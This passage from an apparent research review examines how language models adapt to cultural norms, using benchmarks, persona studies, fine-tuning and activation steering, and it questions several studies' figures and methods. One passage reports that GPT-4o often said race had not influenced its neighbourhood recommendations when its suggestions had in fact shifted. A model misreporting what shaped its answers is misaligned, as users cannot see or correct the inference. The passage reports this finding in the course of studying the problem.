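
Some misses may not be errors. Plenty of people in West Java presumably eat eggs for breakfast, but the scoring accepts only porridge. West Java is also a province of Indonesia, so if a question offers one option for West Java and another for Indonesia, an answer that suits both places can still count as a miss. Without scores from people who live in each region, it's unclear how high compliance could go.

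The C3 prompts offer some evidence on whether the models lack knowledge, since they supply a fact for every option. These facts barely changed the overall distribution of the models' choices. Arora and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and it was at most 0.018 for every model. They conclude that the models' preferences are too entrenched for facts in the prompt to shift.

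The C3 prompt doesn't specify which culture the answer should reflect. It contains the facts that eggs are popular in the United States and porridge in West Java, followed by a question about what people usually have for breakfast. Nothing in the prompt favours porridge, so a model that interpreted every fact correctly could reasonably give the same answer as before.

Many individual answers also changed, even though the divergence was small. Arora and colleagues varied the order of the four facts while keeping the options in place. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same culture in all four orders for 69% of the questions, but GPT-5.4 Nano did so for only 36%. Whenever a model's choice changed with the order, at least one choice must have differed from its answer without facts. The models also picked the option whose fact came first 28 to 42% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.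 Developers who list facts about several cultures should therefore vary the order during testing.

The exact divergence figures are uncertain too. Llama's is 0.0017 in the summary table but 0.007 in the text. The figures for DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and Gemma are also higher in an appendix than in the summary table. All these figures are small, so the discrepancies don't change the overall conclusion.

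The experiment lacks a prompt that gives both the target and the facts. If the prompt said that the user is in West Java and that porridge is a common breakfast there, a model that had answered wrongly only because it lacked this knowledge should choose porridge. A model that still chose toast would be falling back on its default. Without that condition, the index measures how often the prompt failed but can't distinguish between these two causes.

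### Thin coverage or unusual norms?

DiSCo can't separate the effect of limited training data from the effect of distance from the models' default either, because Arora and colleagues chose the two groups of cultures by how often the models picked them with no context. The "low-resource" cultures are the three that the models picked least, which could reflect a lack of training data, options far from the default, or both.

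*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 everyday situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models made larger errors for societies with lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (correlations from −0.52 to −0.77). But those societies also tended to have more unusual norms and to rate the situations more alike. Adjusting for these two properties removed most of the link with development, and in some analyses all of it.

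This suggests that unusual norms are a large part of the problem, but it doesn't rule out missing information. A model with little information about a society may guess something close to the world average. Its errors will then be largest where norms are unusual, so adjusting for unusual norms also removes some of the effect of missing information. None of the four models reproduced the differences that the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic, which does look like a result of missing information.

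Models can still struggle with well-documented cultures. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) deliberately chose five countries with plenty of data: China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. Six small models each held short conversations with a larger model playing a local person, and a judge scored them from −1 for breaking a norm to 1 for following it. Without any help, all six did best on New Zealand and worst on China or Japan. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 0.21 for New Zealand and −0.47 for China.

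There is surely much more text about China than about New Zealand, so the amount of data can't be the main reason. A culture's distance from an English-speaking default is a better explanation, although the Chinese scenarios may also have been harder.

### Tests with invented norms

Testing a model with invented norms removes the uncertainty about its training data, because the model can't have learned them there. Liu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with 15 scenarios. They changed real norms, for example from respecting seniors in all situations to respecting children in all situations. The other speaker had a number instead of a name, and their culture was unknown.

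Gemma4-E4B had to work out each norm from conversation. After each conversation, it received a score and wrote down the norms it thought had applied, and these notes went into its next prompt. Its average score rose from −0.422 without notes to −0.033 with them. This is a large improvement, but it still broke the norms about as often as it followed them. With only 15 scenarios, the upward trend over repeated conversations was not statistically significant.

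In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used 48 arbitrary rules, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". A newcomer model answered difficult exam questions alongside two models that already knew the rule. These two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed the rule, and otherwise replied "No response."

The newcomer could not learn the rule from a record of past rounds alone, even when it was a leading Claude model. It did better with a separate step that inferred the rule or edited the answer to match examples, but the results varied widely between rules and models.

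The models also copied habits that had nothing to do with the rule. In one case, the rule was to include a particular symbol, but some of the other speakers also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The model described the rule as requiring all four. When Wynn and colleagues limited answers to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, the models kept copying the habits. The strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its rule-following.

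This result is a reason for caution about using exemplars for little-known cultures. A model with some knowledge of Indonesian gift-giving can infer which feature of an exemplar matters. Without such knowledge of a custom, it may copy a speaker's personal habits along with the norm. However, this test used rules about wording and format, so the results might differ for etiquette.

*SCENE* (2026) also tests whether models can infer a made-up group's unstated norm, here from short group chats. None of these three experiments measures how well a model applies an invented custom that a developer states in the prompt, which is the test needed to evaluate norm prompting. Wynn and colleagues left this test out on purpose because it would reduce the task to following instructions.

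### What a stated norm can repair

Stating a norm in the prompt can make up for a model's limited knowledge of that norm, because the model no longer has to recall it. *CultureForest* (2026), a test covering 53 countries and regions, gave models the three norms behind each question. This consistently improved their scores, but the gains stopped growing beyond a certain model size. Beyond that size, models more often went wrong because they failed to use a norm than because they didn't know it.

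How well a model knows cultural norms can differ a lot from how well it uses them. GPT-5.2 recognised fewer of the norms than the other large models but scored highest on the questions. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did hardly any better on questions whose norms they knew than on the others. In open-ended answers, the large models broke the relevant norm less than 1% of the time but failed to address it 26 to 47% of the time.

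Larger models did not have smaller regional gaps. GPT-5.2 judged all four options correctly for 53% of all questions, but its scores for its best and worst regions differed by 46 points. With about 100 questions per region, chance alone would produce a gap of just over 20 points, so some of the difference is real. The published gains from supplying norms are averages over all regions, so they don't show whether the gap narrowed.

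CultureLens gives better evidence, because adding the country to a true norm helped in nearly all of its 75 countries. Arif and colleagues found that when a norm differed from the model's default and the prompt gave both the norm and its country, the models followed it 88 to 91% of the time for the five English-speaking countries and about as often for the other 70.

All 75 countries have a profile in the Cultural Atlas, so this doesn't show what happens with a culture that has almost no written record. It also doesn't cover regions such as Assam or Northern Nigeria. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) found that a line about the audience clearly improved translations from English for Japanese readers, and that detailed instructions added only a little more. It predicts that low-resource cultures will need detailed instructions, but it tested only Japanese.

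Stating one norm also doesn't teach the model about the rest of the culture. A prompt about breakfast in West Java doesn't help it answer questions about weddings there. A model that knows little about a culture is also less able to detect mistakes in the prompt. Across the 75 countries, the models followed false norms more often for the countries they knew less about, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.56. Developers therefore need to state more norms for cultures the model knows less well, and have more reason to check each one.

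Notes in the prompt help less when the situation is new to the model. When Liu and colleagues reused a model's notes in situations it had already attempted, Gemma4-E4B's score rose by 0.21 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.18. In new situations, the gains were only 0.12 and 0.06. The repeated situations had an advantage because the prompt always included the model's notes from its earlier attempt at the same situation. A developer can get a similar benefit by writing norms for the situations users ask about, but a general rule about presents may still not help a user whose friend is watching on a video call.

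## Can a prompted model handle people who follow only some of their culture's norms?

Current models do poorly with people who follow only some of their culture's norms. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, gave five models a simulated user's earlier conversations and then a health question from that user. The best model took account of only 6.5% of the norms the user followed. Listing the norms in the prompt raised the best result to 27%. The models did better with norms that the user rejected, but mostly because their ordinary advice ignores those norms. The test probably makes the models look worse than they are, since it requires answers to include more than a good doctor would.

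### Why people are harder than test items

Most cultural tests give the model a country or a norm and accept one right answer. Real users seldom state their country or the norms they follow. A woman in Jakarta who wants help with a birthday party might mention that it has to end before evening prayers and that her mother is choosing the menu. The model has to notice these hints and work out what they imply. She may follow one norm by avoiding pork and break another by opening presents in front of her guests, so the model can infer little about one norm from her following another.

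A person's norms can also conflict. If a user's grandmother hands her a present and asks her to open it, respect for elders favors opening it, while the gift norm favors waiting. A separate norm writer like the one in NORMCRAFT can select a norm that applies to the question, but it can't determine whether this user accepts that norm.

### Sixty simulated patients

Varadarajan and colleagues built their personas from health norms in six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The norms came from Mosaica, a knowledge base that specialists compile by interviewing communities. A language model extracted 13 to 20 norms per culture and linked each to the values behind it. The researchers then checked the results by hand.

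Each culture has ten personas. A persona accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each value at random, and the average decides what happens to a norm:

*μ* = (sum of the scores of the norm's values) / (number of those values)

The persona follows the norm if *μ* is above zero, avoids it if *μ* is below zero and is neutral if *μ* is zero. For example, one Afghan norm is to hesitate before asking questions or disagreeing, which the researchers link to respect for authority and to politeness. A persona who accepts both values follows the norm, a persona who rejects both avoids it, and a persona who accepts only one is neutral.

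GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 past conversations for each persona. Three were about health or daily life, and 15 started from real people's requests to a chatbot. A persona could say that they eat halal food but not that they are Afghan or Muslim. Communication habits appeared only in the persona's style, such as saying "yes" to show that they are listening rather than to agree.

Every persona asked the same 52 questions from online health forums, for a total of 3,120 combinations. The models answered in four settings. In the first, they received only the question. In the second, they received the past conversations before the question. The third added an instruction to look for cultural cues and tailor the advice to them. In the fourth, the system prompt listed the persona's norms and stated which ones the persona followed or avoided.

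### Following, avoiding and their harmonic mean

For each norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation on how the answer should take it into account. GPT-5.2 also judged which recommendations each answer met. The follow rate is the share met for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms the persona avoids. Neutral norms don't count. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two rates:

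score = 2 × follow × avoid / (follow + avoid)

With the norms in the system prompt, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 0.222 and an avoid rate of 0.509. Its score was the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.222 × 0.509 / 0.731, or 0.309, compared with an ordinary average of 0.366. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate and can never be more than twice that rate, so a model can't make up for ignoring one group of norms by doing well on the other.

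In each cell below, the first number is the follow rate and the second is the avoid rate, both in percent.

| Model | Question only | Past conversations | Conversations and cultural reasoning | Norms listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 / 47.3 | 6.5 / 51.7 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 22.2 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 / 38.2 | 4.9 / 45.3 | 10.5 / 46.9 | 26.7 / 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 / 38.2 | 4.4 / 46.0 | 5.1 / 46.4 | 23.7 / 27.7 |
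| Llama 90B | 1.8 / 39.7 | 2.6 / 37.9 | 3.8 / 39.0 | 14.5 / 25.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 1.4 / 28.6 | 6.2 / 43.7 | 6.4 / 13.6 | 0.9 / 0.9 |

Varadarajan and colleagues describe the avoid rate as resistance to stereotyping, but GPT-5.2 reached 47.3% with no information about the persona. A standard answer can suit someone who rejects a norm even if the model hasn't adapted to him. For example, a man who doesn't want relatives to make his medical decisions is already suited by an answer that addresses only him. Adding personas' past conversations raised the avoid rate by only 4.4 points, which is a better estimate of how much the model adapted to people like him.

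The same default also explains why the models adapted less to personas who followed more norms. At GPT-5.2's two rates with past conversations, a persona who follows eight norms and avoids two would have 15.5% of the recommendations met, while one who follows two and avoids eight would have 42.7%. The trend would therefore appear even if models did not treat people with strong cultural ties as outliers, as the researchers suggest they do.

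Listing the norms helped people who followed them a great deal, but often made results worse for people who rejected them. For the second group, the avoid rate was lower than with the conversations alone, by 6 points for Gemini, 12 for Llama and 18 for DeepSeek. Llama and DeepSeek even fell below their rates with no information, possibly because a line saying a person does not keep a halal diet still puts halal food into the prompt, and the model then writes about it. Stating what the person does want might work better, but the study didn't compare the two approaches.

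Even the improved follow rates are much lower than the scores on CultureLens, where models got above 90% with the norm and country stated. But each CultureLens question was about the norm itself. Here, the user asks about a headache, and the model has to bring in several norms that the question doesn't mention, much as it had to with the trap questions about taboos.

Qwen's figures mostly reflect missing answers. With extra context, it often produced a long chain of reasoning and no final answer, in about half of cases according to the researchers. More than half of its answers must have been missing when the prompt listed the norms, because its avoid rate was only 0.9%. If half had arrived and been as good as those it gave when shown the past conversations, the rate would have been about 22%.

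Afghan personas fared worst, with an average score of 0.088 and low rates for both following and avoiding. Varadarajan and colleagues suspect that the training data covers some cultures better than others. That may well explain part of the gap, but the lists of norms also differ in difficulty. The Afghan list includes a preference for a female voice on sensitive matters and a need for early reassurance about privacy, which few people would expect in a written answer about a skin complaint. With ten randomly generated personas per culture, some of the gap could also be due to chance.

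### How far to trust these scores

The judge, GPT-5.2, is a weak point. Two people checked 50 answers and agreed with each other 74% of the time, while GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%. If two raters each marked a quarter of the recommendations as met at random, which is roughly the share that models met, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The judge may therefore have done little better than chance, though this comparison is rough because the researchers don't give the share marked as met in their sample.

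GPT-5.2 also wrote the past conversations, helped select the questions and wrote the recommendations. It was one of the models under test, so its top scores with past conversations deserve some suspicion. It is also unclear which models were tested, because the description of the experiment includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the results replace it with DeepSeek-R1 without explanation.

The published overall scores for the first setting don't match the formula. GPT-5.2's published score with no context is 0.036, but applying the formula to its two rates gives 0.065. Past conversations therefore raised its score from 0.065 to 0.115, a smaller improvement than in the published figures.

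A perfect score would not be desirable either. The average Chinese persona follows or avoids nearly 16 norms, and the checklist covers all of them for every question, including a reluctance to make appointments on dates containing the number 4 and a norm about organ donation. GPT-5.2 judged each of the 52 questions relevant to more than 90% of the norms, which is hard to believe for a question about a rash. Some norms also call for caution more than accommodation. For example, patients who stop taking a medicine once they feel better need a warning, whatever their culture. The researchers didn't score answers by doctors who know these communities, so no one knows what a good score would be.

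The personas also leave out some of the people the test is meant to represent. Someone who accepts one of a norm's two values and rejects the other counts as neutral on that norm, so the test skips it. This happens with 6.2 of the 13 norms for the average Afghan persona, and these are the norms a person is most likely to feel torn about. A persona also can't hold all the values behind a norm and still break it, as the dinner guest in Egypt did when he emptied his plate.

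Comparisons between settings are more reliable than the scores themselves because the checklist stays the same. They support fairly well the findings that models pick up little from past conversations and that listing the norms helps models follow them much more than it helps models respect a person's refusal to follow one.

### When a preference goes against the norm

*Whose Norms?* isolates one part of the problem by telling the model what a person wants. For example, the norm at a dinner in India is to wait for the host, but a guest would rather start while the food is hot. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. The paper treats neither choice as correct in itself.

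The models differed widely. Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often. Models generally relaxed a norm more often for reasons of identity, health or diet than for comfort or convenience.

Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models applied the norm more strictly in Asia and the Middle East than in English-speaking, other Western and Latin American countries. They also applied it more strictly to locals than to foreigners, so an Indian guest who wanted to start early got less freedom than a visitor from far away who wanted the same. Leniency is reasonable for a visitor who doesn't know the custom, but this pattern leaves the least room for people who know their own culture's norm and have decided against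 it.

The researchers also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 of these situations and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans allowed themselves slightly less. "What would an Indian guest do?" and "What should a guest in India do?" are therefore different questions, and a prompt that confuses them may produce a good answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask.

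People agreed with each other least about situations in their own country. This fits older findings in psychology that people see more variety within their own group than in others. It also suggests that a one-line norm is most open to dispute among the people it describes. However, the study measured agreement as the share of a group that picked the more popular option, which can't be below 67% in a group of three. It collected about 33 judgments per situation and question, then split them by country and demographic group, so the comparison is fair only if the groups were of similar size.

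Models often picked the option that most people chose, but they were poor at identifying which situations divided people. The best correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the disagreement among people was 0.24. The models' leanings also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Llama was the most permissive model in the main test, but when it answered the same survey questions as people, it chose the norm more often than they did.

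### What a name or a hobby suggests

In these scenarios the model is told what the person wants. In ordinary use it may have only a first name, which chatbots often store in their memory of a user. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions in prompts that included "My name is" and one of 900 first names from 30 countries. A language model judged whether each answer favoured the culture the name came from, and its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time.

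The effect was modest on average. The share of clothing answers that favoured the name's culture rose from 0.1% without a name to 5% with one, and for traditions it rose from 6.1% to 9.8%. But Japanese, Korean and Indian names produced increases of 20 to 35 percentage points. For names with small effects, the judge's errors could account for much of the difference between countries.

Models can misjudge a user's culture when several countries share the user's name. Among the answers to a user called Juan, 13.9% favoured Mexico, 11.3% the United States, 6.2% Spain and 3.0% Peru, so a Peruvian named Juan may get advice that fits neither him nor his country. When Pawar and colleagues asked the models to name a single country of origin, the models gave another country for 92.5% of the Canadian names, although they had listed Canada as a possibility. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening,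 because a larger or better documented culture replaces a smaller one.

Interests, like names, can signal a user's background to a model. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations with three small models. In some, the user never stated their background but mentioned things stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup. The researchers trained a probe to predict the user's group from the model's internal state. After six exchanges with such stereotypical content, the probe predicted an Asian user in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral exchanges. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

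The models rarely stated such guesses when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers to questions like "What is my race?" The guesses could still affect responses to other requests. When a user who had never claimed to be Korean asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about K-pop and Korean street food.

Stating an identity helped, but not always enough. When users stated their gender and then discussed hobbies stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe found the wrong gender in Llama up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers also mentioned the wrong gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points. The probe results call for some caution because, after neutral conversations, the same method suggested that Gemma and Llama classified users as children. The changes in Gemma's answers are stronger evidence.

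In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied advice with larger consequences. They sent seven American chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations, then compared the suggestions with official figures on race. Some requests included a line such as "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only mentioned an organisation or interest associated with a group, or used features of its dialect. Suggestions shifted strongly when race was stated, less when it was only implied by an organisation or interest, and only slightly, if at all, when the dialect changed.

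The researchers then asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its suggestions. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended to Black users were 35.6% Black on average when it answered yes and 15.9% when it answered no, compared with 12.5% when it had no hint of the user's race. Its "no" answers were therefore often wrong, though the shift in those cases was much smaller than when it answered yes.

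*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* warns against judging a model's bias from a single cue, because different cues to the same background can give different results. Developers who test a chatbot only with "I am from Indonesia" won't learn how it responds to an Indonesian name.

### Replacing a person with the group's average

Giving the model a fuller profile doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict how 1,000 World Values Survey respondents had answered 55 questions. The profile gave each person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. For GPT-5.1, it raised accuracy, measured as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own, from 0.584 to 0.613.

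The researchers also measured how far each set of answers was from the typical answers of the person's demographic group. Their homogenization rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to those typical answers than the person's own were. The rate was 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with about 50% if the model's answers were replaced by those of a randomly chosen member of the same group. In five of the seven models, the pull toward the group was stronger than it was with randomly shuffled group labels, so the profile's content explains some of the pull in those models.

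Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but the best possible guess would look much the same. If a model is told only that someone is a 45-year-old graduate of a certain social class, the typical answers of such people are a sensible prediction, and a model that always gave them would have a rate of 100%. Nothing in the profile set this graduate apart from the others. The result is a good reason not to treat a demographic profile as knowledge of a person, but it doesn't show that the models ignored information they were given.

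Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered the rate in all seven models, to 32.4% for GPT-5.1. The researchers present this as a partial return of individuality. But GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, to 0.539 after conversations about careers and 0.574 after conversations about investment, both lower than with no information about the person. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern. The two models' answers became less like the group's but no closer to the individual's. GPT-5 wrote these conversations from demographic profiles, so they may have contained little about what the real respondents thought. The researchers also checked 80 real conversations, but they measured only how far the answers were from the group's, not whether they suited the person.

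Cultural adaptation can also reduce variety across a set of texts. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) examined maths problems that models had adapted to different languages and regions. In all 21 combinations of language and model, the adapted problems drew on a narrower range of names, foods and places. Entropy, a measure of variety, fell by 0.06 to 0.30 bits, which is equivalent to having 4 to 19% fewer equally common options to choose from. Each problem may look suitably local, but a pupil who works through a hundred of them will see the same names more often.

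### When does adapting become stereotyping?

One argument against a chatbot adapting its answers without being asked is equal treatment. Two students with the same grades and budget who ask which universities to consider should presumably get the same list, even if only one has mentioned a Black charity. Kantharuban and colleagues point to redlining, the historical practice of denying housing and services to minorities in parts of American cities, as a reason not to let race shape advice on where to live. The chatbot may also infer a user's identity wrongly, since anyone can like Japanese films. If it then denies having made an inference, the user has no chance to correct it.

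However, advice that ignores culture favours users whose norms it already fits. Kantharuban and colleagues found that White users got similar suggestions whether or not they mentioned their race, because the default already suited them. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get advice that fitted as well. The low follow rates in CCBench reflect the same disadvantage. For example, a patient who wants her family involved gets advice written for someone who decides alone. Pawar and colleagues accept that suggesting sushi to a user named Takashi can be welcome, even though they regard names as a poor guide to identity.

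Both sides can accept that a person's own words should count for more than their group. They disagree about what to do before the person has said anything relevant. The right choice depends on both how common the norm is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose that 70% of Indonesian hosts put presents aside and 30% open them. Advice based on the norm then suits more hosts than advice that ignores it. Following the majority is sensible for a birthday party, because a mistake does little harm and the host can disregard the advice. But even if 70% of women in a group wanted their husbands to decide about their surgery, that would be a bad reason to assume that a particular woman does.

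Naming a country raises the same difficulty. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that stating the user's country pushed advice toward collectivist values, such as duty to the family, and describes one model's response as "sycophancy to stated identity". The study's baseline covered only American users, so its comparison partly mixes the effect of naming a country with differences between countries. Still, the user's purpose matters as much as their origin. Someone who writes "I am from India" before asking about a career may want advice that accounts for Indian salaries and visa rules, not a reminder of what parents expect.

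A model can often avoid the choice by stating its assumption. It could tell the woman in Jakarta that many Indonesian hosts open presents later, and that she can ignore this if her friends do it differently. For the surgery, it could ask whom she wants to involve. This makes answers longer, and a chatbot that raises culture in every reply would be tiresome. None of these studies surveyed real users about which adaptations they found helpful and which they found insulting, so we still don't know which ones most people would accept.

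## Do training and internal steering avoid these failures?

Training and internal steering correct some failures that prompts don't, but a prompt that states the country or the norm is hard to beat. Comparing the methods also helps show whether the limits come from prompting or from the models, since another method might bring out customs that a prompt doesn't.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

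*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for training over prompting. It argued that prompts are ineffective for low-resource cultures because the model lacks the knowledge that a prompt is meant to draw out. For each of nine cultures, the researchers paired 50 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether men make better political leaders, with that culture's typical answers. GPT-4 reworded the questions to produce about 500 more examples per culture, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them for about six dollars per model.

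The main test used 59 sets of classification tasks, mostly deciding whether a text was offensive, hateful or spam. With a system prompt such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well", the fine-tuned models scored 8.1% higher on average than GPT-3.5. Adding Wikipedia text about the culture to GPT-3.5's prompt only narrowed the gap to 7.9%.

Fine-tuning is more likely to have made the model more decisive than to have supplied missing knowledge, because answers to 50 opinion questions contain nothing about Turkish insults or Korean spam. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it couldn't judge a sentence without context, while the fine-tuned models usually gave a clear verdict. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the cultural opinions in the training data, but they didn't train a control model on another culture's answers. The Wikipedia prompt was also a weak comparison,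 because a general article about a culture is unlikely to help with spam.

The open-ended test gave different results. On 65 questions about the same seven topics as the training data, Gemini Pro ranked eight of the nine fine-tuned models above GPT-3.5. The Korean model had the largest lead, although it had shown no clear gain in classification. The Turkish model did slightly worse than GPT-3.5.

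Fine-tuning did not reduce scores on most of the reasoning and mathematics tests. But a single model trained on all nine cultures improved only about half as much in classification as models trained on one culture each, so a developer would have to maintain a separate model for each culture to get the full benefit.

Later findings are more favorable to prompts that state norms. The 14B model in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* did better with norms in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, and NORMCRAFT's trained writer still passed its norms to the answering model through the prompt. Training succeeded most clearly in the work of Arif and colleagues, where it increased resistance to contradictory norms but somewhat worsened responses to genuine requests.

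### Making answers agree across languages

Training can also correct a model's tendency to change its cultural assumptions with the language of the question. A British user who asks about famous writers may get Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish, even when the system prompt gives the user's nationality. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) trained three models to answer more consistently across languages.

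In the C-3PO method, a model answers the same multiple-choice question about everyday life in eight languages, without being told a country. If one option gets at least two votes and more than any other, it becomes the preferred answer in all eight languages. Preference training then raises the probability of that answer relative to a rejected one. The method doesn't need a human to decide which answer is right.

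The researchers measured consistency as agreement beyond chance:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is how often two languages produce the same answer, and *P*ₑ is how often they would do so by chance. If four options are equally common and two languages agree half the time, *κ* is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.33. Unreadable answers always count as disagreements, so a model can't raise its score by failing to answer. The table gives the scores across all eight languages, with persona prompts and steering averaged over eight nationalities.

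| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.309 | 0.409 | 0.581 |
| Exemplars | 0.351 | 0.436 | 0.573 |
| Activation steering | 0.309 | 0.412 | 0.581 |
| Persona prompt | 0.324 | 0.424 | 0.618 |
| C-3PO | 0.405 | 0.484 | 0.658 |
| C-3PO and persona prompt | 0.409 | 0.473 | 0.664 |

C-3PO beat every other method on consistency, and the gains carried over to open-ended answers. Because a model that gives every user the American answer in every language would also be perfectly consistent, Resck and colleagues checked how often, for example, a Mexican persona led to the Mexican answer.

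Persona prompts produced the answer matching the persona 42.4% of the time for Qwen, 49.9% for Llama and 58.4% for Gemma. Steering vectors made from the same personas produced it only 29 to 32% of the time, while guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Combining C-3PO training with the persona prompt gave 43.2%, 43.1% and 55.9%, respectively. The training made answers more uniform across languages but didn't make them fit the persona better, and the fit was clearly worse for Llama.

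Llama also lost 7.8 percentage points on cultural questions about the eight countries in the training data. A variant of the method that accepts a looser consensus recovered most of both losses. C-3PO changes how likely the model is to give each of its possible answers, but adds no facts about any culture.

Changing the weights also affects users who haven't stated a nationality. Someone who asks in Korean about a typical breakfast, without saying where they live, probably wants to hear about a Korean breakfast. Resck and colleagues accept that adapting the answer to the language is often right here, and recommend consistency training only where a persona defines the expected culture. A chatbot that serves both kinds of user would need some way to switch between models.

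### Steering toward a country

Activation steering is more selective because a developer can turn it on or off for each request. The usual method runs a model on pairs of prompts, one with the target feature and one without, and averages the difference between the internal states. This gives a vector *v*, which the developer adds to the internal state *h* at a chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets how strong the push is, and a negative value pushes the other way.

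Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, used steering to bring out knowledge that a model already had. They give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when the question mentioned Japan.

In the steering test, Gemma 2 9B chose between a local and an American answer, such as two first names. The prompt was in the local language alone, in English with a line such as "I live in Turkey", or in the local language with a steering vector applied. The table's last column shows how much of the gap between the first two conditions the vector closed.

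| Questions about | Language only (%) | Steering (%) | Country stated (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 65% |
| First names | 60.7 | 73.7 | 90.9 | 43% |
| Culture (written by a model) | 55.7 | 60.6 | 78.6 | 21% |
| Culture (CulturalBench) | 75.2 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 16% |

Steering helped in all four sets, but a sentence in the prompt naming the country helped more. Even one local word in the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap. Steering worked best for names and cities, where the model mainly has to avoid the American option, and helped much less with questions about culture.

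Another test suggests that the vector makes the model use its existing knowledge rather than adding to it. The researchers averaged the vectors for every culture except one, then applied the average to the one left out. The share of local answers for Russia rose from 55.1% to 69.1%. Because the averaged vector came from prompts about other countries, it is very unlikely to have contained facts about Russia, so it probably led the model to answer for the place where people speak the language.

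Steering did better than the country cue when the models wrote stories. Veselovsky and colleagues generated 30 versions of each of 24 stories and measured how similar the versions were. Stating the country raised the average similarity score by 0.041, while steering raised it by only 0.007. A language model judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture. However, steering changed Gemma's multiple-choice answers less than the country cue did, so its stories may have been less stereotyped partly because steering had a weaker effect. A fair comparison would use equally local stories from both methods and include readers from each culture.

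### Steering one value and moving another

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tested whether developers could precisely adjust one cultural value, using the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They turned survey questions into 600 dilemmas, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then measured the probability that each of three small models gave to each option, rather than asking for an answer in words.

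They made a vector for each axis from the difference between opposing choices, with no country in the text. Steering along one axis also moved the model along the other:

*E* = |unintended movement| / |intended movement|

The ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so pushing Gemma one unit toward secular values would also move it about 0.77 units on the scale from survival to self-expression.

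Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated among people, at 0.474 between countries. But if both axes have the same spread, a country one unit further along one axis would be only about 0.47 units further along the other on average. The axes therefore appear to be more tightly linked in the models than among people. This makes it difficult to steer a model toward a country that is more traditional than the model's default but also places more weight on self-expression.

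Combining steering with a country profile in the prompt brought the models closer to the survey data for Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam than either method did alone. The improvement was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and country. This is the best result for steering among these studies, but the comparison favoured steering because the researchers chose the steering strength that minimised the distance to each country's survey position but did not tune the prompts this way.

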